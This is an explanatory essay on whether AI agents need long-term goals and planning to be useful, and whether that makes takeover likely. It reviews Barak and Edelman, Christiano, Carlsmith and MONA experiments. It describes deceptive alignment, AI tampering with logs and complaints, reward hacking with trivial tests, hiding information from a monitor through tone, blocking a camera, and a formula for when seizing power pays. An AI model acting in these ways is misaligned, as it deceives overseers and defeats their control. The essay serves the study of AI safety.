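# Planning horizons: useful AI work compared with seizing power

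## What the argument says and what "planning horizon" means

Instrumental convergence is the thesis, in the philosophy of artificial intelligence (AI), that agents with unrelated final goals would still have reason to seek power and resources, because these help with almost any final goal. For example, more money would help both a missionary and a property developer. An agent here is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal, including people, companies, and AI systems that can run programs, send messages and spend money.

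Much of the concern about advanced AI rests on the thesis that a capable AI system would have a reason to seek power if its goals differed from what its makers intended. Power-seeking means acting to gain or keep resources, access or control beyond what the system's principals (the people it acts for) have authorized. The extreme case is a takeover, in which AI systems gain lasting control that humans cannot reverse. One objection grants that power is useful but holds that seizing it requires longer plans than the work people pay for, against more resistance and with less room for mistakes. If so, AI systems could do an enormous amount of paid work without the planning ability that a takeover needs, or without giving any weight to outcomes in the far future.

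### Why useful power is not yet sought power

The philosopher Nick Bostrom argued in *The superintelligent will* (2012) that sufficiently intelligent agents with widely different final goals will pursue much the same intermediate goals, because these are useful as means. Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, lists the usual candidates: survival, protection of one's goals from change, better thinking, better technology and more resources. He also cites a small demonstration in which the AI company OpenAI trained two teams of AI players at hide-and-seek in a simulated space with movable blocks and ramps. The players were rewarded only for seeing or staying out of sight, but they learned strategies that depended on controlling the blocks and ramps. Carlsmith adds that it is unclear how much planning they did.

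In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, Thorstad (2026) splits Bostrom's thesis into two claims. "Goal Realization" is the claim that certain things would raise an agent's chance of reaching its goal, across many goals and situations. "Goal Pursuit" is the claim that many intelligent agents would be likely to pursue those things. Bostrom infers the second from the first, and Thorstad thinks this inference needs its own argument. Money would help with many of his goals, he writes, but he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values other people's welfare, fairness and the rule of law. Most people want a salary but almost nobody seeks control of the world, so an argument for catastrophe must also show that agents would pursue power to the point of permanently disempowering humanity.

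Thorstad refrains from robbery for moral reasons, but someone without scruples may still be unable to plan a robbery that works. And someone who needs cash for tonight's rent gains nothing from a robbery that takes three months to prepare. The planning objection concerns these two obstacles, lack of ability and a deadline, and does not depend on the AI system having scruples.

Carlsmith, who takes the risk of takeover seriously, also ties power-seeking to opportunity. He observes that most people would cross the street to pick up a billion-dollar check, though most would not devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company. His version of the thesis covers only systems that make and carry out plans using a model of the world. They must also have strategic awareness, meaning the model is good enough for the system to work out which routes lead to power and what power would bring. The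 Go-playing program AlphaGo lacks this awareness because it models only the game.

Even for systems that meet these conditions, Carlsmith calls the thesis empirical rather than conceptual. He imagines an AI system in charge of an electrical grid that schemes to supply only one of two towns, against its designers' wishes, but never considers a plan for gaining control of anything more. Such a system is possible, but Carlsmith suspects that reliably producing one through training would be "a delicate dance."

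Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, formalized the thesis in decision theory and found at least some truth in it. He doubts that it predicts much, because an observer who knows nothing about an agent's final goals cannot always rank its options by how much power they offer. He concludes that the thesis predicts more for agents with a good chance of gaining absolute or near-absolute power. That chance depends partly on how well the agent can plan.

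### The objection, step by step

Written out, the objection has four steps.

1. Most paid work divides into pieces that are short and that someone can check.
2. Taking power needs plans that are longer, that other people oppose, and that a single exposed mistake can ruin.
3. So an AI agent can be useful enough for people to deploy it without having the planning that a takeover needs.
4. So usefulness alone does not make power-seeking likely.

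A parallel version of the argument replaces planning ability with concern for the future. Step 3 then becomes the claim that an agent can be useful even if it cares about nothing beyond the current job.

Premise 1 is an empirical claim about jobs and how buyers judge the results. The computer scientists Barak and Edelman defend something close to it in *AI will change the world, but won't take it over*. They write that software developers, architects, engineers and artists deliver a product that people can evaluate on its own merits, while the leaders of companies and countries set strategies that nobody can assess with confidence until they are carried out. A short piece of work may still produce something that lasts. A bridge has to stand for decades, but engineers can test its stability before anyone builds it. The premise would be weaker if much of the value lay in work that is hard to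 divide into smaller tasks, and Carlsmith expects people to want whole factories, companies and political projects automated.

Premise 2, about what taking power requires, is partly empirical. The claim about opposition nearly follows from the definition of takeover, since people who stand to lose control permanently will resist if they understand what is happening. The claims about length and ruinous mistakes are empirical and depend on how capable the AI systems are, how good the defenses are and who is watching. Carlsmith notes that an extremely capable system can do a lot of harm even in a short time.

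Step 3 looks like a plain inference, and it makes only the modest conceptual claim that an AI can be useful without planning a takeover. Applying it to the systems that companies will build also requires the empirical claim that training for short, checkable work does not produce long-range planning as a by-product. Carlsmith thinks such training might produce it, because planning is so generally useful that it could appear in heavily optimized systems whether or not their designers want it.

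Step 4 is also conceptual, and it widens the scope from takeover, the subject of premise 2, to power-seeking of every size. Carlsmith's examples of power-seeking include an AI system making backup copies of itself and getting access to more computing resources, and either might take a few minutes. Read strictly, the four steps support a conclusion only about takeover. Extending it to smaller unauthorized acts would require a further premise about how much planning those acts need.

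### Four things called a horizon

In ordinary speech, a planning horizon is how far ahead someone plans. Writers on AI use "horizon" more loosely, and four quantities need separate names.

Task length is the time a skilled human needs for a task, used as a measure of the task's difficulty. METR, a research organization that tests AI systems, uses it to report its measurements on the page *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*. A model's 50% time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80% time horizon is the length at which it succeeds 80% of the time.

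Elapsed time is the clock or calendar time a plan takes from start to finish. A fast agent can shorten the part spent on its own work, but it can't shorten the wait for an outside event such as an election.

An agent's horizon of concern is how far into the future outcomes still matter to its choices. Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, gives the example of a person who cares most about winning the timed chess game in front of them. That person should not spend the game accumulating resources to invest in better chess-playing.

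An episode is the stretch of activity over which training computes an AI system's reward. It is part of how the system was trained and need not match anything about how the system later behaves.

Suppose a firm asks an AI agent to move its invoicing program from an old programming language to a new one. A skilled programmer would need a week, so the task length is about forty working hours. The agent finishes in one hour, which is the elapsed time. If the agent's choices don't depend on what happens after the handover, its horizon of concern is also an hour. In training, each similar job might have been an episode that ended after twenty minutes, when the tests ran.

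A second agent could have the same skill and speed but also give weight to outcomes ten years away. It would produce the same invoicing program in the same hour, and the firm could not distinguish the two agents with its tests. But the second agent could have a use for power that takes years to gather, while the first has none. Elapsed time can also be much longer than task length. For example, an agent that sends a reminder every January for ten years has an elapsed time of a decade but a task length of a few minutes.

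A system rewarded only over short episodes may still develop concern for what happens after they end. Barak and Edelman, who favor short-term systems, concede in a footnote that training in short episodes could accidentally produce long-term goals "for subtle reasons," though they expect avoiding this to be easier than fixing misaligned long-term goals. Carlsmith suspects that reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) on tasks with many sequential steps would by default tend to make an agent care about outcomes further in the future.

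*The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of research on AI agents, instead defines a task as "long-horizon" by how many sequential decisions or actions it requires, regardless of how long a person would take to do it. The survey also traces confusion in research on agent memory to the word "long-term," which sometimes means beyond one episode and sometimes beyond one session of use. It reports that the harness, the software that runs a model and manages its tools and memory, often limits the length of the tasks an agent can complete. The same model completes longer tasks in a better harness, so a measured time horizon describes the model and harness together.

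Barak and Edelman call a goal "long-term" if achieving it takes planning over large scales of time, complexity and number of agents, on the order of those needed to take over the world. They say an agent has a goal if pursuing that goal is the simplest explanation of its actions in retrospect. This definition is about behavior, so describing an AI system as concerned with something doesn't imply that it has feelings.

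### Two jobs compared

Barak and Edelman describe both kinds of work that the objection contrasts. Their example of ordinary work is an AI software developer that receives a specification, for instance as unit tests (small programs that check whether code behaves correctly), writes a module to meet it, and is rewarded if the module passes. In a footnote, they suggest that planning a takeover might involve setting up many companies to earn large sums, running successful political campaigns in several countries and building laboratories undetected.

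| | Software module to a specification | Takeover plan from the footnote |
|---|---|---|
| Length | Hours to weeks of one skilled person's time; less on the clock for a fast agent | The work of many people over years, at a pace that customers, voters and builders help to set |
| Opposition | Usually none; the customer wants the module to work | Competing firms and rival candidates from the start; governments too, if they learn the purpose |
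| Tolerance of error | High; a failed test shows the mistake, and the agent can edit the code and run it again | Mixed for the companies and campaigns; very low for the laboratories, which have to stay hidden |

The contrast is clear in extreme cases and less clear in between. People also found companies and run campaigns for a living, and many mistakes in that work are recoverable errors, which someone can notice and undo before they end the plan. An owner of many companies can lose one, and a party that loses an election can stand again. But a secret laboratory that investigators have found cannot become secret again, and its discovery would throw suspicion on the companies that paid for it. In this example, most of the intolerance of error in premise 2 comes from the need for concealment, so a route to power that required less hiding would leave more room for mistakes.

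Some paid work is closer to the right-hand column. If a module wipes a customer's only copy of its records, no later test can undo the error, and code that guards a bank account faces determined opponents. The share of valuable work that is like this bears directly on premise 1, the claim that most valuable work comes in short, checkable pieces.

### Ability and concern

An agent would attempt a takeover for its own ends only if it could carry one out and cared about outcomes far enough in the future for the takeover to be worthwhile. The objection therefore holds if deployed systems lack either the ability or the long-term concern, and its opponents have to show that these systems are likely to have both.

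One half of the argument is about ability, meaning whether AI agents can sustain long plans against opposition when some errors can't be undone. Evidence for this half can come from the lengths of tasks that models complete, from simulated businesses, strategy games and network attacks, from what agents have done without authorization, and from the history of humans seizing power. The other half is about concern, meaning whether distant outcomes would affect the choices of useful agents. That depends on what customers want, what training instills, and how quickly power would make up for the effort of getting it.

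Barak and Edelman address both ability and concern, arguing that AI systems can be very useful with only short-term goals and that AI will have its smallest advantage over people with AI tools in long-range strategy. Grace focuses on concern, arguing that humans seldom have goals a hundred years ahead and so may have limited economic reason to train AI systems that do. Carlsmith replies that strategic planning is among the most useful things an AI system could offer, so developers will have strong incentives to build it. Thorstad and Tarsney doubt that an AI system would seek power just because power is useful to it, for reasons that have little to do with planning. METR measures task length, which is evidence about ability but little evidence about concern.

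## Whether useful AI needs long-term goals

In their 2022 essay, Barak and Edelman assume that some AI system will far outperform today's humans across many fields, a premise that many skeptics of AI risk reject, but they still doubt that such a system would take control. They argue that this "loss of control" scenario can happen only if two hypotheses are true. The first is that a powerful AI with long-term goals will exist. The second, which is much stronger, is that in several key domains "only AIs with long-term goals will be powerful," so a country or company that used only short-term AI would fall badly behind its rivals.

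Most of the essay is about the second hypothesis. Barak and Edelman accept for the sake of argument that someone may build an AI that plans over years. But that AI would face people who by then have short-term AI systems to write their software, secure their networks and do much of their research. So the relevant contest is between humans with short-term AI and a long-term AI that may have short-term helpers of its own. They picture two rival firms, one with a human chief executive and AI engineers and advisers, the other run and staffed entirely by AI.

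One firm would use AI to advise its human leaders, and the other would make an AI its chief executive. The adviser simulates the effects of possible decisions and recommends some of them, but a human decides. Each recommendation comes with a reason that people can check, for example that selling a product at a loss will raise market share. The AI chief executive picks a whole strategy that has no short explanation, like a chess program that gives up its queen because it has an answer to every possible reply. The strategy works only if the company sticks with it, so the company would have to follow the AI blindly. Barak and Edelman, who make the chess comparison, find AI advisers plausible. They see almost no evidence that strategies like the queen sacrifice succeed in the real world, and they doubt that a sensible board would trust an AI that much.

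One reader commented that an AI needs to find only one strategy with a large advantage, so the essay would have to rule out all of them. Another suggested that long-term systems might be only mildly better, as if they had about 50% more computing power, and that almost everyone might adopt them anyway, even though the second hypothesis would be false. One of the authors replied that if returns shrink and training costs climb quickly as the horizon grows, the most economical systems could keep a fairly short horizon for a long time.

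### Skill at long range

The first of the essay's six claims is that extra skill at processing information gives less and less advantage as the horizon gets longer. In weather forecasting, large numerical models beat simple rules by a wide margin over a few days, but the margin shrinks further ahead until the best forecast is little better than the average for the season. Barak and Edelman also cite the forecasting researcher Philip Tetlock, who advises forecasters to work on questions that are too hard for a rule of thumb but not impossible to answer. They expect AI's advantage over people to be largest in that middle range, where engineers work, and smallest where chief executives and politicians work.

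The evidence about people comes from the Swedish army, which gave cognitive tests to the men it examined for service. Economists later matched the scores to the men's occupations and earnings. Judging by the figures, the test scale has an average of 5 and a standard deviation of 2.

| Occupation (Swedish men) | Cognitive score | Standard deviations above average | Annual earnings (Swedish kronor) |
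|---|---|---|---|
| Chief executives, 10–24 employees | 5.8 | 0.4 | 675,000 |
| Chief executives, 25–249 employees | 6.2 | 0.6 | 1,046,000 |
| Chief executives, 250 or more employees | 6.7 | 0.85 | 1,926,000 |
| Members of parliament | 6.4 | 0.7 | 802,000 |
| Lawyers and judges | 6.8 | 0.9 | 568,000 |
| Doctors | 7.4 | 1.2 | 640,000 |

Doctors score higher on cognitive tests than the chief executives of the largest firms, who earn three times as much as doctors. Barak and Edelman argue that if processing information quickly were the key to leading a company, chief executives would come from the top 0.1% of scores. They think it implausible that companies would do better with cleverer leaders, given how much companies pay the ones they have.

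The AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano accepted much of the essay in a long reply. He agreed that AI's comparative advantage will probably lie in short, well-defined decisions. He thought it unrealistic that AI systems would improve themselves rapidly and without limit, and he shared the authors' doubts about an AI that outwits humanity with an unfathomable master plan. He also thought that deliberately focusing on narrow systems could postpone the point at which alignment failures become fatal, though not indefinitely. He put the chance of an AI takeover at 10–20%, so he agreed that it probably would not happen.

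But he called the inference from the army scores the weakest point of the article. He wrote that competent chief executives are quite smart, even if they don't get extreme scores on one particular test. Cognitive ability has many forms that are only modestly correlated, so the best person on one measure is seldom the best on another. Experience also matters a lot, and boards don't choose perfectly. He thought the chief executives' high pay, above-average scores and ability to move between companies were, if anything, evidence that their ability greatly affects how firms perform.

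Christiano has the stronger argument. An occupation's average score shows who gets the job but not how much better a smarter person would do it. The scores in the table also rise with firm size, and running a larger firm should involve longer-range decisions that affect more people. This is the opposite of what the first claim would suggest, at least within this one occupation.

Another commenter objected to the comparison with weather. Long-range weather forecasts fall back on the average because the weather stays within limits, so next July will be roughly like other Julys. Wealth and technology have kept growing for centuries, and they are nowhere near a limit that matters for this argument. One author answered that a simple rule captures the predictable growth in such a system, while the rest is noise over the long run, which hurts complicated strategies more than simple ones. The commenter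 replied that some processes are slow and others fast, and that a planner can start from the slow ones and work backward to what to do now.

Both could be right about forecasting without settling what it means for power. Gathering money, computing power and allies is a simple strategy that doesn't require detailed predictions of the distant future. Chaos makes intricate plans fail but does little harm to an agent that accumulates resources and waits. But people can follow the same strategy, and they start with nearly all the resources.

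### What short-term training produces

The remaining claims concern how developers build AI. The second is that people may be able to extract equally powerful short-term parts from a long-term system. Barak and Edelman mention AlphaZero, a program that learned chess by playing itself, and Stockfish, a chess engine that borrowed some of AlphaZero's ideas and now beats programs like it. They add that checking an answer is usually easier than finding it, so a complex system could explain its reasoning to a simple checker. Christiano did not see how anyone would extract such parts, even in principle, and did not count Stockfish as a successful example. The third claim is that an AI system's performance may depend on data and computing power in a fixed way, so a system could not improve itself without limit just by rewriting its own code. This claim is more about how fast AI improves than how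 far ahead it plans.

The fourth claim, and the most mathematical, is that reinforcement learning struggles when a reward comes only after many actions. Suppose an agent takes H actions, receives a reward only at the end, and has a probability p of reaching a dead end with each action. The chance of avoiding every dead end is (1 − p)^H, which falls exponentially as H grows. With p at 1%, an agent gets through 100 actions about 37% of the time, but through 1,000 actions only about once in 23,000 attempts. Reinforcement learning works by comparing better and worse outcomes, so if almost every attempt earns nothing, there is almost nothing to learn from. AlphaZero avoided the problem because chess allows few moves at each turn and a program can return to an earlier position and try another move, which nobody can do with a company.

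The fifth claim, which follows from the fourth, is that there will be powerful systems whose training objective covers only a short stretch of output. The standard example is a language model trained to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word). Such a model could still pick up long-range skills on the job, but Barak and Edelman think this would add little. They estimate that a worker takes in about 2 million tokens of text a year, while a future AI might train on a trillion. That would equal half a million years of the worker's reading (the essay says five million, apparently a slip).

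Barak and Edelman's sixth claim is that a long-term goal will emerge reliably from short-term training only if it is correlated with the training objective or causally related to it. They suppose that their AI software developer, once in use, also writes the tests for its own future work. They argue that it would not accept a low score now for writing a faulty test to collect easy rewards later, because training rewarded each task separately and never rewarded the total. Similarly, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, doesn't repeat one word forever, because its training scored one token at a time. Doing so could have earned it a high total score for prediction, since each repetition makes the next one easier to predict.

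### How correcting faults can lengthen an agent's concern

Christiano thought the essay had considered only one way for long-term AI to prevail, in which developers want long-range planning and train for it. He described two others that could operate even if every customer wanted only short tasks done.

The first begins with a firm that wants good code. Its AI understands programming, servers and users very well, but may be worse than a person at long-term planning. The firm can train it with process-based feedback, where reviewers read the code, ask the AI to explain its choices and score the work on paper. Or it can use outcome-based feedback, where the firm runs the code, measures the computing resources it uses and watches what users say in the first hour. Christiano expected outcome-based feedback to be very helpful, especially where the AI is a better programmer than its reviewers,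 so he expected competition to push firms toward it.

But the firm's measurements are an imperfect guide to code quality, so outcome-based feedback also rewards code that hides evidence of trouble, tampers with logs, or fakes and deletes user complaints. Writing such code doesn't require long-term planning, because the reward arrives within the hour.

The firm's attempt to fix this can lengthen the AI's horizon of concern, even though the firm only wanted a short job done. Some weeks later, the firm discovers that the AI suppressed complaints, so it labels those incidents as bad examples and trains on them. The AI could learn not to tamper, or it could learn not to tamper in ways that the firm will discover later. Both lessons fit the examples, but under the second, the AI's choices depend on what an investigator will find weeks or months later. If the firm repeats this cycle each time it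 catches a fault, the remaining faults will be the ones it can't catch or can't reverse.

The same selection could happen without any such training. Christiano asked readers to imagine that 5% of AI systems have long-term goals and 95% have short-term ones. The 95% take every chance to tamper, and their owners find out and drop them, leaving the 5% that waited. He guessed that tampering had about a 40% chance of becoming a significant problem soon enough to matter if developers kept using roughly the methods of the time.

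The authors' side answered that this story needs nearly flawless concealment, because some damage would come to light and executives would notice their losses. A factory's carbon emissions mostly harm other people, but a dishonest AI would harm the firm using it, much as a very disloyal employee would, and companies spend a lot to avoid that. Barak also thought that firms could divide the work so that one AI wrote a feature, another tested it and a third evaluated its performance. Each would have a clear and measurable goal, and firms could avoid training them on results after deployment.

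Christiano accepted that tampering would hurt the employer somewhat. But the easiest response to a fault that hurts the employer is often to train it away, and he feared that step. He compared overseeing many specialized AIs to people with no software experience trying to supervise the senior engineers building Amazon, when those engineers care only about looking good that day. He would accept a claim of a 75% chance of no serious problem, but he thought 99% would be hard to defend. Barak replied that he did not like to put probabilities on such events.

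The cost of tampering to the employer is a good reason to expect firms to discover it, but a weaker reason to expect them to fix the cause. A firm that sees complaints arriving again this month can't easily tell whether the AI has stopped hiding them or has become better at it.

Christiano's second mechanism is deceptive alignment, in which an AI performs well in training because this serves some other goal. If a system happens to have a long-term goal during training and understands that training will alter it if it scores badly, it has a reason to score well, whatever the goal is. Many different long-term goals would therefore produce high scores, while among short-term goals only something close to "score well on this task" would. Christiano thought that training could push toward either kind, and that which one results is a messy empirical matter. Behavioral tests would not help much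 to tell them apart, because both kinds of system behave well in tests. He gave deceptive alignment a 25% chance of becoming a serious problem that resists simple fixes.

If he is right, the sixth claim offers less protection than it seems to. A long-term goal needs some connection to the training objective, but a system that understands its situation can connect almost any goal to it. One coauthor called the story plausible but speculative, and doubted that anyone could predict such tendencies without close analogies in existing systems. If a system stored its goal separately from the part that plans, developers might be able to penalize long-term goals directly.

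### Long tasks and "wanting"

In 2023, AI systems did badly at long tasks such as large engineering projects, and they also showed few signs of wanting anything. Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies risks from advanced AI, claimed that year that these were more or less the same fact. His claim calls into question the distinction between useful short-term systems and dangerous long-term ones.

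Soares used "want" in a behavioral sense, with no claim about feelings. A system wants an outcome if it keeps turning back toward that outcome whatever obstacles appear. Nobody would say that a blender wants to blend apples, but people might start to if it spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in. Long tasks in a complicated world bring many surprises, so Soares argued that any system that reliably completes them must be good at getting around obstacles to reach a fixed target. He added that the target need not be the one developers trained for. Natural selection favored humans who left descendants, but humans wanted food, warmth and friends, and eventually they invented birth control. A system with a wrong target and a general skill at removing obstacles would treat an attempt to shut it down as another obstacle.

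Christiano objected that this definition covers too much. A system that is good at answering "Which action would best achieve X?" will also answer the question for Y. If it is connected to tools and asked for X, it will work around obstacles to X, so by Soares's definition it wants X. But its user can change what it wants by typing a different request. Arguments for AI takeover depend on wants that people can't control or test, and he accused Soares of switching from one sense of "want" to the other. Christiano expected that a system that earns high reward across many settings would likely want reward or something correlated with it. He thought this tendency would grow with general competence and had no special link to long tasks.

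In an earlier argument about prediction, Soares said that the world is too large and chaotic for anyone to write a full plan in advance, just as nobody can list all of a chess program's moves before the game starts. The planner has to keep running as events unfold, so a person who relies on it is relying on an agent. Others replied that a person can ask for the next good action at every point. One commenter imagined training an AI for a six-month objective by having a human review each hour of its work and rate how much it seemed to help. Such an AI would more likely aim for the reviewer's approval than for the six-month objective.

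Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* describes how an AI could make long-term plans without having long-term goals. Suppose you want to make a billion dollars legally and ethically by the end of next year and don't know how. Your AI can make a year-long plan and adjust it as things change, but it cares only about whether you reward its next suggestion. If you can recognize good next steps, Carlsmith argues, the AI's best way to earn a reward is to suggest steps that actually lead to the billion dollars. He also gives reasons why this may not be much comfort. Some tasks may be too hard to check, developers may not be able to produce systems with only short-term goals, a simple change may give a short-term system long-term goals, and training directly for long-term results may work better.

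One participant observed that the disagreement is partly about words, since a system that wants whatever its user asks for would be very safe but would still count as wanting things. A commenter who doubted the link asked Soares for predictions that would distinguish his theory from others, and another replied that nobody yet knew how to measure whether a system is "tool-like." The existing evidence concerns skill. *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks* describes simple tests of traits such as persistence and adaptability, and reports that one adaptability test correlated at 0.95 with scores on SWE-bench, a set of real software problems. This preliminary result fits Soares's view that completing hard tasks depends on adjusting when things go wrong. It can't show whether the system would keep adjusting toward the same target after the user changed the request or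 the job ended, as a takeover would require.

### How developers train agents now

The essay's claims about training fit the language models of 2022 better than today's agents. Developers still begin with next-token prediction, but they then use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps. In *MONA*, Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025) expected this trend toward longer training horizons to make undesired strategies more sophisticated. Many of these agents also use tools. *Proof-of-Use* (2025) examines agents that search the web and query databases during training, and so help choose the information used to compute their reward. Barak and Edelman thought a software agent would have no reason to cheat in a similar situation.

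Their fourth claim still describes a real difficulty. *Position* (2026), a paper on whether language models serve their users' well-being, argues much the same thing. Feedback becomes sparse and noisy over long horizons, so training relies on whatever signal is frequent and easy to collect. For a chat assistant, training therefore favors replies that are agreeable and keep the conversation going, because nobody measures whether the user is better off a year later. This supports the essay in one way, since it suggests that a developer's long-term intentions do not easily become a model's long-term goals.

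But by the same formula, the difficulty can shrink as agents make fewer fatal mistakes. If the chance of one per step falls from 1% to 0.1%, an agent gets through 1,000 steps about as often as it used to get through 100. A model already trained on a vast amount of text makes fewer such mistakes than one that starts from nothing. In software, a developer can also restore a saved copy of the program and let the agent try again, much as AlphaZero returned to an earlier position. Since 2022, the tasks that agents complete have grown much longer. The claim remains more convincing for companies and election campaigns, where results take years and nobody can restart.

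Barak and Edelman were also too optimistic about flawed measurements. They recognized that an AI might "overoptimize" against its tests, but expected that standard techniques for restraining a model during training could probably fix this. The review *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) treats the problem as structural. Reward hacking means earning a high reward through behavior the designer didn't want. According to the review, the gap between the measured reward and the true aim widens predictably as optimization gets stronger, until quality falls while scores still rise. This supports the first half of Christiano's first mechanism, that outcome-based feedback rewards looking good, but doesn't address the second half, that corrections lengthen the horizon of concern.

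Developers also have direct reasons to train for concern beyond the episode. Carlsmith notes that companies want, for example, the highest possible profit over the next year. Training for harmlessness also involves long-term concern, because a developer wants its model to refuse to help build a bomb even if the bomb won't go off for ten years. Carlsmith thinks much valuable work, including a lot of AI safety research, doesn't require long-term goals, but that people may well train systems to have them anyway.

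By Barak and Edelman's reasoning, a short, well-defined objective makes far-reaching goals less likely. This reassurance weakens as episodes get longer, though an episode of several days is still much shorter than a plan of several years. None of these findings measures how far into the future any deployed model's goals extend.

### Training that looks one step ahead

Farquhar and colleagues at Google DeepMind tried to keep AI useful over long horizons while limiting how far ahead training optimizes. Their method, myopic optimization with non-myopic approval (MONA), is meant to prevent multi-step reward hacking, in which an agent earns a high reward through an undesired strategy that takes at least two coordinated steps.

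Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts the current action to raise the expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the reward for the current step, r₂ and r₃ are the rewards for the next two steps, and γ is a number, usually just below 1, that makes later rewards count for less. An early action can therefore earn credit for a reward that it sets up ten steps later, even if nobody understands how. MONA adjusts the action to raise only r₁ plus an approval score, which is an overseer's judgment of how useful the action will be for the rest of the task. The foresight comes from the overseer, so the agent learns long-range strategies only if they make sense to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that an agent trained this way has an incentive to influence the current state, reward and approval, but not later ones.

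They compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three small environments, using the same rewards for both methods. The first environment closely resembles Barak and Edelman's software developer example. A version of Google's Gemini 1.5 Flash model first wrote test cases for a programming problem, earning a reward if they were valid and correct, and then wrote code, earning a reward if it passed those tests. Under ordinary training, the model learned to write correct but trivially easy tests, followed by code that passed them without solving the problem. It earned a high reward but scored poorly on separate, high-quality tests. Under MONA, it earned a lower reward but wrote better code.

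Barak and Edelman were therefore right that an agent has no reason to write weak tests when training scores each step separately. But an episode of just two steps was enough to produce the behavior they had dismissed when the reward for the second step counted toward the first.

In the second environment, the same model summarized invented loan applications and then decided on each one from its summary alone. A second model penalized any mention of the applicant's nationality in the summary. Farquhar and colleagues built the data so that nationality always predicted the correct decision, while cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. With ordinary training, the agent learned to convey nationality through the summary's tone. It described a Welsh applicant's finances favorably and an English applicant's identical finances with doubt, and the second model rarely penalized these summaries.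 When the researchers changed only the nationality on an application, this agent's decisions got much worse, while the MONA agent's did not.

This result may not show that monitoring teaches concealment, as it does in Christiano's story. During the experiments, the researchers once accidentally reversed the sign of the penalty, so that training rewarded mentions of nationality, and the agent still left them out and hid the information in the tone. They think the model was already disinclined to mention nationality before training began.

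The third environment was a simple grid in which an agent had to push one block into a hole. A camera ended the episode when it detected a block going in, but an agent that first pushed a block in front of the camera could score twice. Agents that optimized only one step ahead pushed in one block as intended, while agents with a longer optimization horizon learned to block the camera. When the researchers added random errors to the approval score, agents needed a somewhat longer horizon to complete the task at all, but even with large errors some settings gave good performance without cheating.

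MONA stops working if the approval depends on outcomes. In the loan task, the researchers tried having a fixed copy of the model finish each case and basing the approval score on how well it did. The agent quickly learned to pass nationality to the copy through the tone of the summary. Approval must depend on whether a plan looks good to the overseer in advance, which makes it a form of process-based feedback.

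MONA also does nothing to prevent cheating within a single step, such as flattering a user or hard-coding the expected answers into a program. The agent still has a reason to mislead whoever gives the approval. The method removes only an incentive that reinforcement learning creates, so it does not rule out long-term goals that come from elsewhere in training. It addresses Christiano's first mechanism much more than deceptive alignment.

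MONA may also reduce performance. In 2016 the Go program AlphaGo played a move that expert observers first took for a blunder and later recognized as brilliant. An overseer would not have approved it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues don't recommend MONA for today's systems, where they think the possible harm is limited and better monitoring should come first. They propose it for much more capable systems whose plans people could no longer judge by results.

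How much short-horizon training weakens agents matters for Barak and Edelman's second hypothesis, because developers will abandon such training if it produces much weaker agents. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), a small first follow-up, reproduced the grid experiment but replaced the perfect approval score with one learned by a classifier, which is closer to what a developer would have in practice. The best of these agents never cheated, but they pushed in the block as intended only 11.9% of the time, compared with 99.9% under perfect approval. The paper attributes the gap to too little optimization in a low-budget pilot study, so a larger effort may narrow it.

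## When seizing power pays for an agent with a limited horizon

An agent that does useful work and cares about only a limited stretch of the future could still have a reason to seize power, as long as it could do so soon enough to benefit. How far ahead it must care depends on how long the attempt takes, what the agent gives up to make it, and how likely it is to succeed.

### Carlsmith's conditions

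Carlsmith lists what an AI system would need for a takeover attempt to make sense from its own point of view. He assumes that the system chooses its plan partly because it expects the plan to lead to takeover, and that it judges its chances fairly accurately.

To choose to seize power, an AI system must be able to make plans, act on them and keep to them. It also needs strategic awareness, and its search for plans must be wide enough to include a takeover. It must care about causing some outcome in the world, and its temporal horizon must be long enough for the takeover to succeed and for the system to use the power afterward. Even then, the incentives must favor the attempt over the best peaceful alternative.

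His example of an inadequate horizon is an AI that has five minutes to fetch coffee. If it can't take over the world in five minutes, taking over the world doesn't help. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell's better-known line that "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead," which means that even an AI with this simple goal has a reason to survive. The two remarks are compatible because the AI needs to keep running for those five minutes but can't use power that arrives next year.

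Carlsmith concedes that the horizon condition is a weak point in the classic argument for AI risk. Demand for year-long tasks gives developers a reason to build systems that care about the next year, but the classic argument often assumes that an AI will care about the entire future of the universe.

A modest goal can still come with a long horizon if it has no deadline. Carlsmith recalls Bostrom's story of an AI told to make at least one paperclip, which takes over the world so it can keep checking that the paperclip exists. The story also assumes that a takeover has almost no downside for the AI, since the extra certainty about one paperclip is worth very little.

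One reader of Carlsmith's conditions doubted that users would want strict deadlines. A good assistant with five minutes to make coffee should notice if one more second would make it far better, and an AI with twelve months to earn money should notice if it could earn much more in thirteen. So developers may prefer an AI whose concern for later outcomes fades gradually to one whose concern stops on a set date.

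Carlsmith (2023), in *Scheming AIs*, considers systems that want only a high reward on the current episode. If a takeover needs six months and the episode is shorter than that, the reward is settled before the system has any power to use, so an attempt can't raise it. If the episode is long enough, such a system might try to escape or take over to secure its reward. Carlsmith suggests training on shorter tasks as one fairly simple way to reduce the risk.

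### A simple model

The following calculation uses invented numbers to illustrate how these conditions interact. An agent earns b per month from its ordinary task and cares about the next H months, so it expects to earn bH if it keeps working. A takeover attempt lasts T months, during which the agent loses a share f of its earnings. The attempt succeeds with probability p, and the agent then earns U per month. If it fails, the agent earns nothing more, as if its operators had shut it down.

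The attempt is therefore worth (1 − f)bT + pU(H − T) on average. Setting this against bH and rearranging shows that, when pU is greater than b, the attempt pays only if

H > T(1 + fb/(pU − b)).

Seizing power is worthwhile only if the agent's horizon covers the attempt and enough time afterward to make up for what the agent lost by making it. If pU is less than b, the agent would earn less on average after the attempt than in its job, so no horizon is long enough.

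Let b = 1, U = 10, f = 0.5 and T = 6 months. With a 30% chance of success, the agent gains from seizing power only if it cares about more than 7.5 months. With an 11% chance, the threshold is 36 months. The same formula gives the lowest chance of success that would justify an attempt at each horizon.

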